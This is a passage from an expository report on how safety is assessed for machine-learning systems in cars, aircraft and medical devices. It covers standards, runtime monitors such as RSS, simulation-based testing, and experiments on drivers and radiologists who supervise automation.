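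Networks have grown enormously since 2020, and more varied data probably reduces disagreement between them on common inputs, but it cannot remove disagreement on inputs that the data does not constrain. Underspecification also makes software updates less reassuring. A company that retrains its network with the same method, on almost the same data, may get a program that matches the old one on every test but behaves differently on some untested inputs.

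### Accidental cues and changed conditions

Sometimes the wrong model scores higher on a test. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues studied networks that look for pneumonia in chest X-rays and found that a network could identify almost perfectly which hospital system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in the images from one hospital system than in those from the others, so recognising the source was a good way to guess the diagnosis. A network that relies on this cue does well on a test drawn from the same hospitals and can outscore a network that ignores it. The cue becomes useless or misleading when a new hospital installs the program.

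Engineers call any difference between the data and the conditions of use a distribution shift. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) gives examples from driving. Vision programs made errors when snow partly covered lane markings or a branch was in front of a traffic sign. A program that recognised motorcycles could miss one lying on its side after a crash. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers put four black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a vision program classified it as a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. The experiment shows that the program was using features of the sign that people would ignore, but because the stickers were a deliberate attack, it doesn't show how often cars misread signs in ordinary traffic.

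A current driving system may well handle all of these cases, since developers collect more examples whenever they discover a gap. Cummings doubted that this could continue indefinitely, because each new sensor, and each new condition it is used in, requires more data. The method clearly works for common situations. It works worst for situations so unusual that the company has few recordings of them, or has never noticed that they form a separate category.

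### What the car standards ask about unknown situations

Car makers long had a standard for breakdowns and programming errors, ISO 26262, but none for a system that works as built and still makes a dangerous decision. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua noted in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) that a car could satisfy every rule of this kind and still "crash into everyone and everything" because of bad logic. In 2022, the International Organization for Standardization published ISO 21448, which addresses that gap. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns the harm a car can do when no part has broken but its sensors or program are not good enough for the situation.

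The standard sorts driving situations by whether engineers know about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| | Engineers have identified the situation | Nobody has identified it |
|---|---|---|
| The car behaves safely | Known safe: a pedestrian on a crossing in daylight | Unknown safe: an odd vehicle that the car happens to avoid |
| The car behaves unsafely | Known unsafe: low sun blinds the camera | Unknown unsafe: a reflection that the program takes for an empty lane |

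Work on the known unsafe area resembles ordinary engineering. If low sun blinds the camera, the maker can add a radar or restrict the operating conditions, then test again. The unknown unsafe area contains the unforeseen failures. Under ISO 21448, makers must search for these, for instance by driving on public roads and generating unusual scenarios, and then argue that the remaining risk is below a limit they have justified. They do not have to eliminate every such failure, but they must keep watching for them after the cars go on sale.

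Nobody can count unidentified dangerous situations, so any estimate of the remaining risk has to be indirect. One way is to measure how often new ones still turn up. If a company found none in its last million miles, the zero-failure formula gives a rate of new ones below about three per million miles, with 95% confidence. Few of those situations might be deadly, but the bound is still far too loose to compare with the human death rate. It also applies only to the roads where the company drove and the software version it used there.

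Testing a long list of scenarios can still miss failures. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that developers may fit a system to the tested scenarios, and they call the argument that it will then handle similar ones "weak at best". Retraining the network to fix its behavior in one situation can also make it unsafe in another without anyone noticing.

ISO added guidance specifically on machine learning in December 2024 with ISO/PAS 8800, a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It treats the data as part of the design, so makers have to say what a data set must contain and why it suits the car's intended use. They then build a safety argument that covers the learned component, and they monitor that component in service. This should make careless data collection easier to spot, but the maker still has to identify what the data ought to contain.

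In the European Union, binding rules for cars and aircraft will come largely from their own sector laws. The AI Act limits its direct application to these products, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

### What aviation regulators accept so far

Aviation authorities are proceeding more slowly. They start from a question that Morris, Maddalon and Miner of NASA's Langley Research Center raised in *On the Moral Hazard of Autonomy*: how can an authority set objective criteria when the designer cannot fully explain how the technology makes decisions? The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), acknowledged in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific regulators that engineers may be unable to describe learned behaviour fully by breaking down requirements.

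EASA's answer is "learning assurance", which means planned checks on the data and the training as well as on the finished program. Applicants must show that their data represents the intended operating conditions, test the model on separate data and give a measurable bound on how much worse it may perform on inputs it has not seen. They must also show that the model behaves the same on the aircraft's computer as on the machine where they trained it. EASA's 2024 guidance lists ensuring the absence of "unintended behaviour" among the main challenges it addresses.

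According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency will at first accept learned components only outside levels A and B, which rules out software whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It also wants the developer to finish the training before the system enters service, so that the program does not change in flight.

These rules are still drafts. EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. In June 2026 it published a further guidance paper, which it said extends to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and to operations that don't require a person to be present. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that by September 2026 the agency had yet to respond to comments on the November proposal or issue a planned second proposal for particular branches of aviation. Industry committees on both sides of the Atlantic are also writing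 a joint standard, ED-324/ARP6983. The first edition is to cover only levels C and D, because the members could not agree on guidance for the higher levels. They had planned to publish it in mid-2026, but the European standards body involved still listed it as under development in an annual report that June (EUROCAE, 2026).

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications. The best known is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. The FAA and Collins agreed on how the company could show compliance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, present this as proof that existing procedures can handle machine learning. They probably can for this product, because the network replaces a slower conventional algorithm that engineers can use to check its answers. The pilot can also ignore the advice, and the software is only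 level D. Engineers have no such algorithm for checking the pedestrian detector in a driverless car, which also has no pilot to overrule it.

The two agencies also disagree about what counts as good evidence. The FAA worries that the joint standard concentrates too much on how developers build a model and too little on how the finished model behaves. It wants measurements such as the expected error and how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, and it wants data across the whole range of valid inputs. Covering that range is realistic for a tool with a few numerical inputs, but a camera image has millions of pixel values, and no data set covers more than a tiny fraction of the possible combinations.

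### Driving with a single network

Many driving programs use one part to detect objects, another to predict where they will go, and a third to plan the car's path. Some companies, including Wayve in Britain, instead train a single "end-to-end" model that turns sensor data into a path.

An end-to-end model avoids some mistakes that engineers make when they divide the work. They choose what one part passes to the next, and they can leave out something important. If the detector outputs a pedestrian only as a moving box, the planner gets no information about whether she is looking at her phone. An end-to-end model can use whatever in the image helps it drive.

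An end-to-end car, which is driven by a single network, is harder to check than one whose program is divided into parts such as detection and planning. In a divided program, engineers can at least require the detector to find 99.9% of pedestrians within 50 metres and measure whether it does. After a crash, they can see whether the car missed the pedestrian or detected her and planned badly. With a single network, the only requirement left may be "drive safely", which is even further from a complete specification than "recognise a pedestrian". Developers can also train the network to report the objects it detects, which helps with diagnosis, but the car's path need not depend on those reports. The case for the safety of end-to-end cars therefore has to depend more on driving results, which accumulate slowly, although this does not show that they crash more.

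### Nobody fully understands large programs or people either

A defender of learned systems can fairly reply that the comparison makes ordinary software look better than it is. Engineers wrote every line of the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine's program, and it still gave patients massive overdoses. Mathematical proof could rule out many programming errors, but hardly any large program has been verified this way. Jackson and colleagues note that such proof is extremely expensive. For seL4, the core of an operating system, about 10,000 lines of code needed some 200,000 lines of proof and 25 to 30 person-years of work.

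Hand-written code is easier to repair, because engineers can often find the responsible lines and change only those, while retraining a network adjusts many weights at once. The difference is one of degree, since a small change to tangled old code can also have surprising effects.

Human drivers are a weaker precedent than they seem for approving opaque systems by testing. No examiner can inspect a driver's brain, yet a practical test of well under an hour is enough for a licence because the examiner can rely on a great deal that the test does not measure. Someone who can see well and drive through town will almost certainly recognise a person in a costume, because people learn what people look like long before they learn to drive. Passing the same test gives no such assurance about a network. There is also a century of crash records for human drivers, and one driver's odd blind spot does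 not appear in thousands of other cars at once.

Society can accept a system it doesn't understand after long experience with it, as it has with human drivers. A new learned system has no comparable record until it has driven a great many miles.

### What a simple monitor can guarantee

If engineers cannot verify a complicated program, they can add a simple one that blocks dangerous actions. Jackson and colleagues explain that the Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller and a secondary one, based on the control laws of the older 747, which keeps the aircraft within limits that the simpler design can handle. In the general version of this arrangement, called Simplex, designers work out the states from which the simple controller can always recover. The simple controller takes over before the aircraft or car leaves those states, so the main controller can be opaque.

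For cars, the best-known set of rules that a monitor could enforce is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues developed at Mobileye, a company that sells driving technology. They accept that no car can avoid every crash, since a car boxed in by traffic cannot stop others from hitting it. They aim instead for a car that never causes one. Their rule for following another vehicle sets a minimum gap:

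d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car keeps accelerating at a during its response time ρ and then brakes only gently, at b. Suppose both drive at 20 metres per second (45 mph), the response takes half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must then be about 40 metres. If the rear car keeps at least this gap and the assumptions hold, it cannot hit the car in front, whatever learned program chose its speed.

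The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the monitor's inputs. If the car ahead has stopped, the minimum gap is about 65 metres. If the perception system wrongly reports that car as moving at 20 metres per second, the monitor will accept a gap of 45 metres, and if the system misses the car altogether, the monitor has no gap to check. Jackson and colleagues made this dependence on perception their main criticism of monitors for driverless cars. The controller may be the hardest part of an aircraft to trust, but in a car perception is harder to trust. A monitor that uses the main program's perception shares its errors.

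Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing separately. One advantage of their solution is that engineers can run each new version of the perception software on old recordings, because a recorded scene looks much the same whatever the new program would have done. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that about 100,000 hours of recordings are enough to support a target of one fatality in a billion hours. The arithmetic works if two sensing systems fail independently. By the zero-failure formula, 100,000 hours without a dangerous error support a rate of about one error in 33,000 hours for each system, so both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

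The assumption that failures are independent also proved false in Knight and Leveson's experiment with multiple versions of a program. A camera and a radar are more likely to fail independently than two programs written for the same task, because they measure different things. But heavy spray can affect several sensors at once, and learned components can fail in the same situations if their training data came from the same streets.

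Giving the monitor its own, simpler perception does not solve the problem. Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor cannot be simple enough to verify and also prevent the collisions it should without intervening unnecessarily. In their example, a laser scanner, or lidar, picks up reflections from snowflakes. If the monitor brakes when 10% of the readings show something close, it will stop for snow on an empty road, but if it waits for 90%, it will ignore real obstacles. Even the 10% threshold could miss a motorcycle, which may block fewer than 10% of the beams. A filter that can distinguish snow from motorcycles would help, but it would add another complicated program to the monitor that engineers have to verify. Automatic emergency brakes avoid some of this complexity by intervening late, so they prevent some collisions and only make others less severe.

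Jackson and colleagues propose certified control, in which the main program must select lidar readings that show the path is clear before the car can drive on. The sensor digitally signs each reading, so the main program cannot invent one. Each reading shows that a laser beam travelled unobstructed to the point where it bounced back. If the readings cover the path densely enough, nothing larger than the gaps between them can be in the way. The monitor only checks the signatures, distances and spacing, which is easier than selecting the readings, just as checking a finished sudoku is easier than solving one. Jackson's team built a version for a small race car and formally verified the checker.

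This lets the monitor check whether something solid is in the path now without relying on the learned perception system, though it still needs working sensors. The sensor readings cannot show that a child behind a parked van is about to run out, or that an officer is waving the car back, so a guarantee against those hazards would need other evidence. Because a stationary car hits nothing, a robotaxi stopped in front of a fire station would also pass every check.

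## What simulation can find, and what it leaves out

Developers address the mileage problem mainly by doing most of the driving in simulation. Thousands of copies of a simulated car can drive day and night without hurting anyone, and engineers can replay each crash with the next version of the software. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 110 studies of "corner cases", the rare situations that driving programs handle badly, and found that 87 proposed ways to identify or generate them. Companies such as Waymo and Nvidia rely on simulation but keep much of their method secret, so most of the public evidence comes from universities testing research software.

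A faster computer is not enough, though, because crashes are as rare in a faithful simulation of ordinary traffic as they are on the road.

### The curse of rarity

Dangerous events are so rare that almost all driving data, real or simulated, contains no information about them. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng called this problem the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 article in Nature Communications.

Suppose a simulated trip has a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a crash. The standard error of a count of rare events is roughly the square root of the count, so engineers who want to estimate the crash rate with a relative standard error of 10% need about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million trips.

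Importance sampling reduces this number by making crashes common and then correcting for the change. Each trip gets a weight, which is its probability in ordinary traffic divided by its probability in the altered traffic. If engineers alter the traffic so that one trip in ten ends in a crash, and every kind of crash becomes 100,000 times as likely, each crash counts as a hundred-thousandth of a crash. In 900 trips they would see about 90 crashes, give or take 9, again a standard error of 10%. The weighted total is 0.0009 crashes in 900 trips, or one in a million. Simulating ordinary traffic would take about 110,000 times as many trips to reach the same precision.

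Real applications rarely perform this well, because someone has to choose which events to make more common. Suppose half of the risk comes from cars cutting in and half from something the engineers never considered, and they make only the cut-ins more frequent. In 900 trips they will almost certainly see only cut-in crashes, so they will estimate the risk at half its true value, and the small standard error will make that estimate look reliable. In about one test in 2,500, the other kind of crash will turn up with a weight close to one, and the estimate will be more than a thousand times too high. The method is unbiased, meaning that its average over all possible tests equals the true risk, but a company that runs the test once will probably underestimate the risk by half.

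### Training traffic to be dangerous

In the 2023 Nature paper *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Liu and colleagues trained the simulated cars around the tested one to learn, by trial and error, which dangerous manoeuvre to attempt and when. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because nearly every moment of driving is uneventful, and the few useful moments get lost among the rest. Feng and colleagues therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the dangerous ones together.

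The researchers then drove a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated traffic. They reported that their method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. A 100,000-fold speed-up would reduce RAND's 275 million miles to 2,750, if it also held for deaths.

Several of the same researchers have since built a safety assessment that an independent tester could run without access to a company's software. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the simulator chooses which vehicle should create danger. For every move a nearby vehicle could make, the simulator multiplies the probability that a human driver would make it by the probability that a crash would follow. It adds up these products for each vehicle, then makes dangerous moves more frequent for the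 vehicle with the highest total while the others drive normally. It weights each trip by the product of the corrections for all the trip's moments.

To estimate whether a crash would follow, the tester has to predict how the tested car will respond. The car's software is a black box, so Liu and colleagues use a model of a human driver in its place. The search is therefore best at finding situations that people also find difficult. If a car has a weakness that people don't share, as Cruise's cars had with articulated buses, the model may predict that situations exposing it are safe. The test would then produce those situations only about as often as ordinary traffic does.

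The simulated crashes also start from human mistakes. Liu and colleagues used the same breakdown of driver errors as NHTSA's crash survey. Each simulated driver has some probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. They adjusted the error rates until the mix of crashes resembled the real one. Their simulated traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's records. This agreement is partly a result of the tuning, and it concerns traffic among human drivers, who may behave differently around a car with nobody in it.

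### How an open-source driving program did

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the assessment on Autoware.Universe, a free driving program popular with researchers. They began with something like a driving test covering 14 skills, with 33 to 99 cases each. They used records of human driving to set the difficulty. For cars cutting in, for example, they left out any case that required harder braking than they had observed in people.

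Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It collided in 79% of the cases where a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in 71% of those where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. In most of the tests it passed, it was overcautious.

The researchers then had Autoware drive about 3,500 laps of a simulated town with dangerous traffic. Its weighted crash rate was about three per thousand miles, roughly 1,000 times that of an average human driver. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems like Waymo's, so this figure can't be used to estimate how often robotaxis crash.

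The result also leaves out perception, the part of driving that Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest to trust. Liu and colleagues simplified the test by giving Autoware the true position of every object, so it crashed that often even though it could not overlook a pedestrian. It would probably have done worse with its own cameras and lidar.

The researchers also tested a Tesla running the company's Full Self-Driving software on a track, where robotic platforms moved a dummy car and a dummy child into its path. The Tesla passed all ten cases. The researchers wanted only to show that such a test is feasible, and ten passes rule out only failure rates above about 26% in cases of this kind.

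### Whose fault a simulated crash is

In some of the simulated crashes, Autoware was on a roundabout and had the right of way when another car entered without yielding. Autoware reacted only once the other car was in its path. Liu and colleagues consider this a weakness, because the other car showed no sign of stopping and Autoware should have driven more cautiously.

By contrast, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, would not count an accident as a failure of the tested car if another vehicle caused it by running a stop sign. Their main complaint is that many test methods create situations in which no car could avoid a crash, then count the crash as the tested car's failure.

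They collected figures from earlier analyses. The testing tool AV-Fuzzer had produced 192 accidents, 151 of them caused by other vehicles. A method that placed vehicles at random and moved them at constant speed produced 1,109 accidents, all caused by the other vehicles. DoppelTest, which avoids this problem by having the program under test control every vehicle, reported 52 accidents, but only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those only in objects that didn't affect how the car drove. Such counts may depend more on the tool than on the car, so they could mislead a developer who uses them to compare two cars.

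Tests can also be too easy, as a variation on an example from Li and colleagues shows. A car that ignores all other traffic is 50 metres from the point where its road merges with a main road. Another car is approaching on the main road at the same speed, and the two collide only if their distances from the merge differ by 10 metres or less. If the tester places the other car at random between 0 and 100 metres from the merge, the car that ignores traffic passes the test 80% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that miles without an incident can be superficial evidence, and that the number of conflicts a car faced and how they ended matter more.

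They also tested eight open-source driving programs for two properties that testers usually take for granted. The first is that a program that copes with a hard version of a situation also copes with easier ones. The second is that a program that can complete a manoeuvre from its start can also complete it from any point along the way. Most of the programs did not show these properties. This is a problem for the driving test that Autoware took, because Liu and colleagues' stated 95% confidence depends on the assumption that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones.

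Li and colleagues recommend short tests without roadworks, in which the tested car must give way, everyone else obeys the rules and a safe response exists. Such tests are a fair way to grade a car but a poor way to predict how many people it will hurt, since real drivers run stop signs and real streets have roadworks.

The two sides could settle many of these cases by asking whether a careful driver would have avoided the crash. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles*, built a program called CARS to apply this test. It first trains a nearby vehicle to provoke a crash. It then replays the scene with that vehicle's movements unchanged, but lets a model of the "careful and competent driver" from a UN regulation control the tested car's speed. If the model driver avoids the crash, CARS attributes the original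 crash to the tested car.

The tested car was at fault by this standard in 88.7% of the crashes that CARS generated, compared with 7.3% to 44.8% for three other methods. The result depends somewhat on the model of a careful driver. Two alternative models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and all three agreed on 73.8% of the crashes. The 88.7% figure fell to 57.5% on recordings of German roundabouts. The model driver can brake but not steer, so it has fewer ways to avoid a car coming from the side. CARS does not yet handle pedestrians or cyclists, and although it can show engineers that a crash was avoidable, it does not estimate how often such a crash would happen.

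### Generating failures with diffusion models

Other researchers have used diffusion models, which turn random noise step by step into something that resembles their training examples. Many image generators use this kind of network. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained such models to produce sensor errors that make a car crash. In their simulation, a car approaches a crossroads and measures the position and speed of one other vehicle, with random errors. The car can speed up or slow down but not change its path.

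The model generates sequences of errors, the simulator runs them, and the model then trains on the 10% of runs that came closest to a collision. After several rounds, it produces crashes far more often than chance would, although it was never trained on records of real accidents.

To check the findings, the researchers also ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. In the hardest case, where a vehicle came from the same road as the tested car, 707 million plain runs produced 1,028 crashes. The table compares the two methods. The gain is the second column divided by the first. Coverage measures how much of the variety among the plain-simulation crashes the model reproduced, on a scale from 0 to 1.

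| Where the other vehicle came from | Crashes per million plain runs | Crashes per million generated runs | Gain | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South (same road as the tested car) | 1.45 | 213,400 | about 147,000 | 0.80 |
| West | 22 | 9,400 | about 430 | 0.43 |
| East | 92 | 16,000 | about 170 | 0.78 |
| North | 757 | 4,800 | about 6 | 0.90 |

The method helped most where crashes were rarest, which is where engineers need it. But for vehicles from the west, the model missed more than half of the variety of crashes. Wang and colleagues know this only because they had already run the huge plain simulation that such a model is meant to replace. If the crashes had been a thousand times rarer, the same check would have taken almost 60 years on their cluster, and nobody would have known which kinds of crash the model had missed.

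*Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies diffusion to whole traffic scenes. Its program selects a few vehicles that could plausibly get in the tested car's way and steers them towards a collision, with a penalty for departing from recorded traffic behaviour. It found 9% more failures than the best earlier method on one collection of recorded driving, and up to 21% more on another. Retraining the driving program on the crashes made it more robust. A company that does this needs a different generator for its final test, because the driving program has already been trained on crashes from this one.

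### New combinations and new elements

Researchers often claim that these methods uncover "unknown" failures. Liu and colleagues give three examples from Autoware, but only one was clearly an unforeseen failure. At a small roundabout, an entering car edged slightly into Autoware's path, and Autoware replanned its route and then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. The developers confirmed the fault and fixed it. The second example, Autoware's response to drivers who push in, is arguably a design choice. In the third, Autoware stopped at a green light because it predicted that a car facing a red light would drive on, a limitation already listed in its manual.

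The roundabout fault was a new combination of familiar elements, and simulation is very good at finding those. If ten vehicles can each be in a hundred different states of position and speed, there are 10^20 possible arrangements. No engineer could list them, and a test fleet would meet very few of the dangerous ones. Such combinations may also account for much of the harm. Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. (Most driving happens in ordinary conditions too, so this doesn't show that unusual conditions are safe.)

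Simulation cannot find an event that the simulator cannot represent. Such an event has a probability of zero however engineers reweight the runs, because the weights only correct the frequency of events that can occur. If the simulated world consists of cars with positions, speeds and lapses of attention, it has no police officer waving traffic through a red light, no flooded lane and no school bus with flashing signals unless someone adds them. A simulation can also exclude errors inside the car. Liu and colleagues gave Autoware the true position of every object, which set the probability of overlooking a pedestrian to zero.

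A simulator can also include an event but give it the wrong probability, which is harder to notice. Wang and colleagues draw each sensor error independently of the one before. If 1% of measurements contain a serious error and the errors are independent, a run of five will begin about once in 10 billion measurements. But if the errors come from low sun, and each spell of glare lasts for five measurements, a run of five will begin about once in 500. Importance sampling can produce the five errors on demand, but it weights the resulting crash using the probability the simulator gives those errors, so any mistake in the noise model carries over into the final estimate.

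Newer generators might produce a wider range of scenes. Liu and colleagues suggest adding "world models", networks that learn from recordings how scenes develop and can generate new ones. A model trained on enough video could show a car something that no test fleet has recorded, such as a horse on a motorway. This could reveal a real weakness, though engineers would still have to judge whether the horse moves realistically and whether the simulated camera image resembles a real one. They would also have no good estimate of how often horses appear on motorways, so they could not calculate how often the failure would occur.

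Simulation therefore reduces the need for road driving without removing it. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed the known ways of cutting road tests and found that each had gaps or other serious shortcomings, and that none could fully replace driving on real roads. The car-parts maker Continental funded the work and would presumably have preferred a different answer, which makes the finding more credible. Simulation and road driving work well together because when a test car encounters something new, engineers can add it to the simulator and try it in a million combinations.

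### Virtual patients

Some makers of medical devices similarly test their products on virtual patients. An automated insulin system reads a patient's glucose level from a sensor every few minutes and adjusts the dose from a pump. Too much insulin can kill, so engineers first try the dosing program on a computer. Each virtual patient is a set of equations for how glucose enters the blood after a meal and how insulin removes it, with constants that vary between patients.

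The best-known simulator of this kind, from the universities of Virginia and Padua, has 300 virtual adults, adolescents and children. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control programs. Developers could then go straight from simulation to studies in people, which were still required.

Insulin control is in some ways easier to simulate than driving, because it involves one patient instead of a street full of people reacting to each other, and researchers can compare predicted glucose levels with measured ones. Still, keeping all 300 virtual patients safe is only limited evidence that a program is safe. Even if they were a random sample of real patients, the result would rule out only dangers that affect more than about 1% of people, according to the zero-failure formula. Simulating the same 300 for another year would add no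 information about patients unlike them.

Here too, the simulator cannot produce events that its equations leave out. Early versions kept a patient's sensitivity to insulin constant through the day, although it changes in real patients, so no number of runs could have revealed a dosing error that depends on the change. A version published in 2018 added this variation. A kinked tube, a meal entered twice, or a low reading caused by a patient sleeping on the sensor will also be missing unless someone adds it. Each is easy to program once engineers know that it happens, and they often learn that from patients.

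## Experiments with people who supervise automation

Makers of autonomous systems cannot find every failure by testing, so they often rely on a person to catch the rest. For example, a driver watches the road while the car steers, or a radiologist checks the marks a program has put on an X-ray. This works only if the person notices the failure, realises it needs a response and responds in time. Researchers have staged failures on test tracks, in simulators and in sets of medical images to see how often people do this.

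### How quickly drivers take over

A takeover is the moment when a person must resume a task that automation was doing. In many driving experiments, the car reaches a situation it cannot handle, and researchers time how long the driver needs to start steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies. Drivers took longer if they were using a handheld device or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker in urgent situations, after an earlier takeover in the same experiment, and when the warning was a sound or a vibration. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age.

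They also found that the spread of takeover times rises with the average, which matters because the slow drivers are the ones who crash. Suppose that takeover times average 3 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds, and follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses. If the car gives 8 seconds' warning, about 1% of drivers will respond too late. If using a phone doubles both the average and the spread, about 20% will. In the talk *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) cautioned that the averages in their analysis hide much slower individuals. They added that it measured only how long drivers took and not how well they drove afterwards, so a driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves into the next lane counts as fast.

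*Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts shorten takeover times by about 65% and head-up displays by about 15%. But a car can give an alert only if it detects that something is wrong. When Cruise's car misjudged the position of a bus's rear end, its program detected nothing that would trigger an alert. In a failure like that, a supervising driver has to notice the problem unaided, and takeover times measured from an alert do not apply. They don't apply to remote assistants either, because the problem can be a wrong answer rather than a slow one, as when an agent misled a Waymo car about a school bus.

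### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a car whose automation was highly reliable but not perfect. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag ahead. The researchers had explicitly told the drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

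The researchers concluded that these drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act, because they expected the car to handle it. That expectation was understandable. By the formula for failure-free records, someone who starts with no opinion and watches a car handle 500 situations should put the probability that it will handle the next one at 500/501. The researchers recommended that automation either not rely on the driver at all or make the driver's role unmistakable.

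With 76 drivers, the true share who would crash could plausibly be between 19% and 39%. If 28% is typical, a supervising driver prevents almost three-quarters of the crashes that such a failure would cause. This is useful, but it cuts the risk by a factor of less than four, while the gap between the failure rates that testing can demonstrate and those that aviation requires is often a factor of thousands.

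Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, used a simulator to test whether drivers monitor automation more carefully after it fails. The automation let drivers do other things until it needed them. Their trust dropped immediately after a failure but later recovered fully, and they stopped the extra monitoring about as soon as the failure ended. The same drivers monitored more and took over more often on a drive that the researchers had made riskier. People apparently adjust to danger they can see, which is little help against a failure that gives no warning.

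### Vigilance and mode confusion

Bainbridge observed that attention to a quiet display soon fades, and the same happens to drivers. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* summarises evidence that people who supervise a car lose track of the traffic and of what the automation is doing. Some pick up their phones, as Uber's safety driver did before a fatal crash in 2018, while others keep looking ahead but let their minds wander. If the automation then fails suddenly, they may not have time to work out what is happening.

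Staying suspicious of automation is also tiring. *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation* describes an experiment in which drivers with little trust in the system looked at the road and controls more often and reported a heavier workload. Those with high trust were more relaxed and spent more time watching videos. A driver who supervises a reliable car has to make this effort every day and almost never benefits from it.

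Better automation can therefore make its supervisor worse at catching failures. Suppose engineers make dangerous failures ten times rarer, and as a result drivers miss 50% of them instead of 10%. Crashes fall by half, so the car is still safer than before. But anyone who assumed that drivers would still miss only 10% would expect a fifth of the crashes that actually remain.

Supervisors also need to know what the machine is currently doing. Mode confusion means that a person is wrong about which mode the automation is in, for instance whether it is on. *Group trust dynamics during a risky driving experience* reports on groups driving a Tesla Model X. In eight groups (44%), people discussed problems with the design of the automation, including mode confusion. One driver had not realised that Tesla's Autopilot was off when an experimenter asked them to turn it back on. In such a case, it is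 possible that neither the driver nor the car is steering, although both are working normally. The researchers mention one earlier explanation, that the car's audio warnings were not noticeable enough, and suggest that talking passengers made the confusion worse. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* lists mode confusion among the common problems with cars of this kind, along with wrong ideas about what the system can do.

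### Doctors who receive wrong advice

A radiologist who checks a program's suggestion usually has more time than a driver, and the image does not change while they study it. The main danger for the radiologist is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it.

Dratsch and colleagues ran an experiment with 27 radiologists, which Sánchez (2026) describes in detail in *Augmentation or erosion?* Each radiologist read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image appeared next to a rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten of these ratings were correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

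| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the images right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The table compares results with correct and incorrect advice, so it does not show how well the same people would have done alone. The AI was also fictional, and it was wrong far more often than any product in clinical use.

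Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study in which nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI marked harmless variations in the arteries as aneurysms, which are dangerous bulges in a vessel wall. Inexperienced readers called these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the marks. This may be because a mark points to one spot, which an expert can inspect and dismiss, while a BI-RADS suggestion rates the whole image. However, 30 readings per group are too few to rule out a modest effect on the experts.

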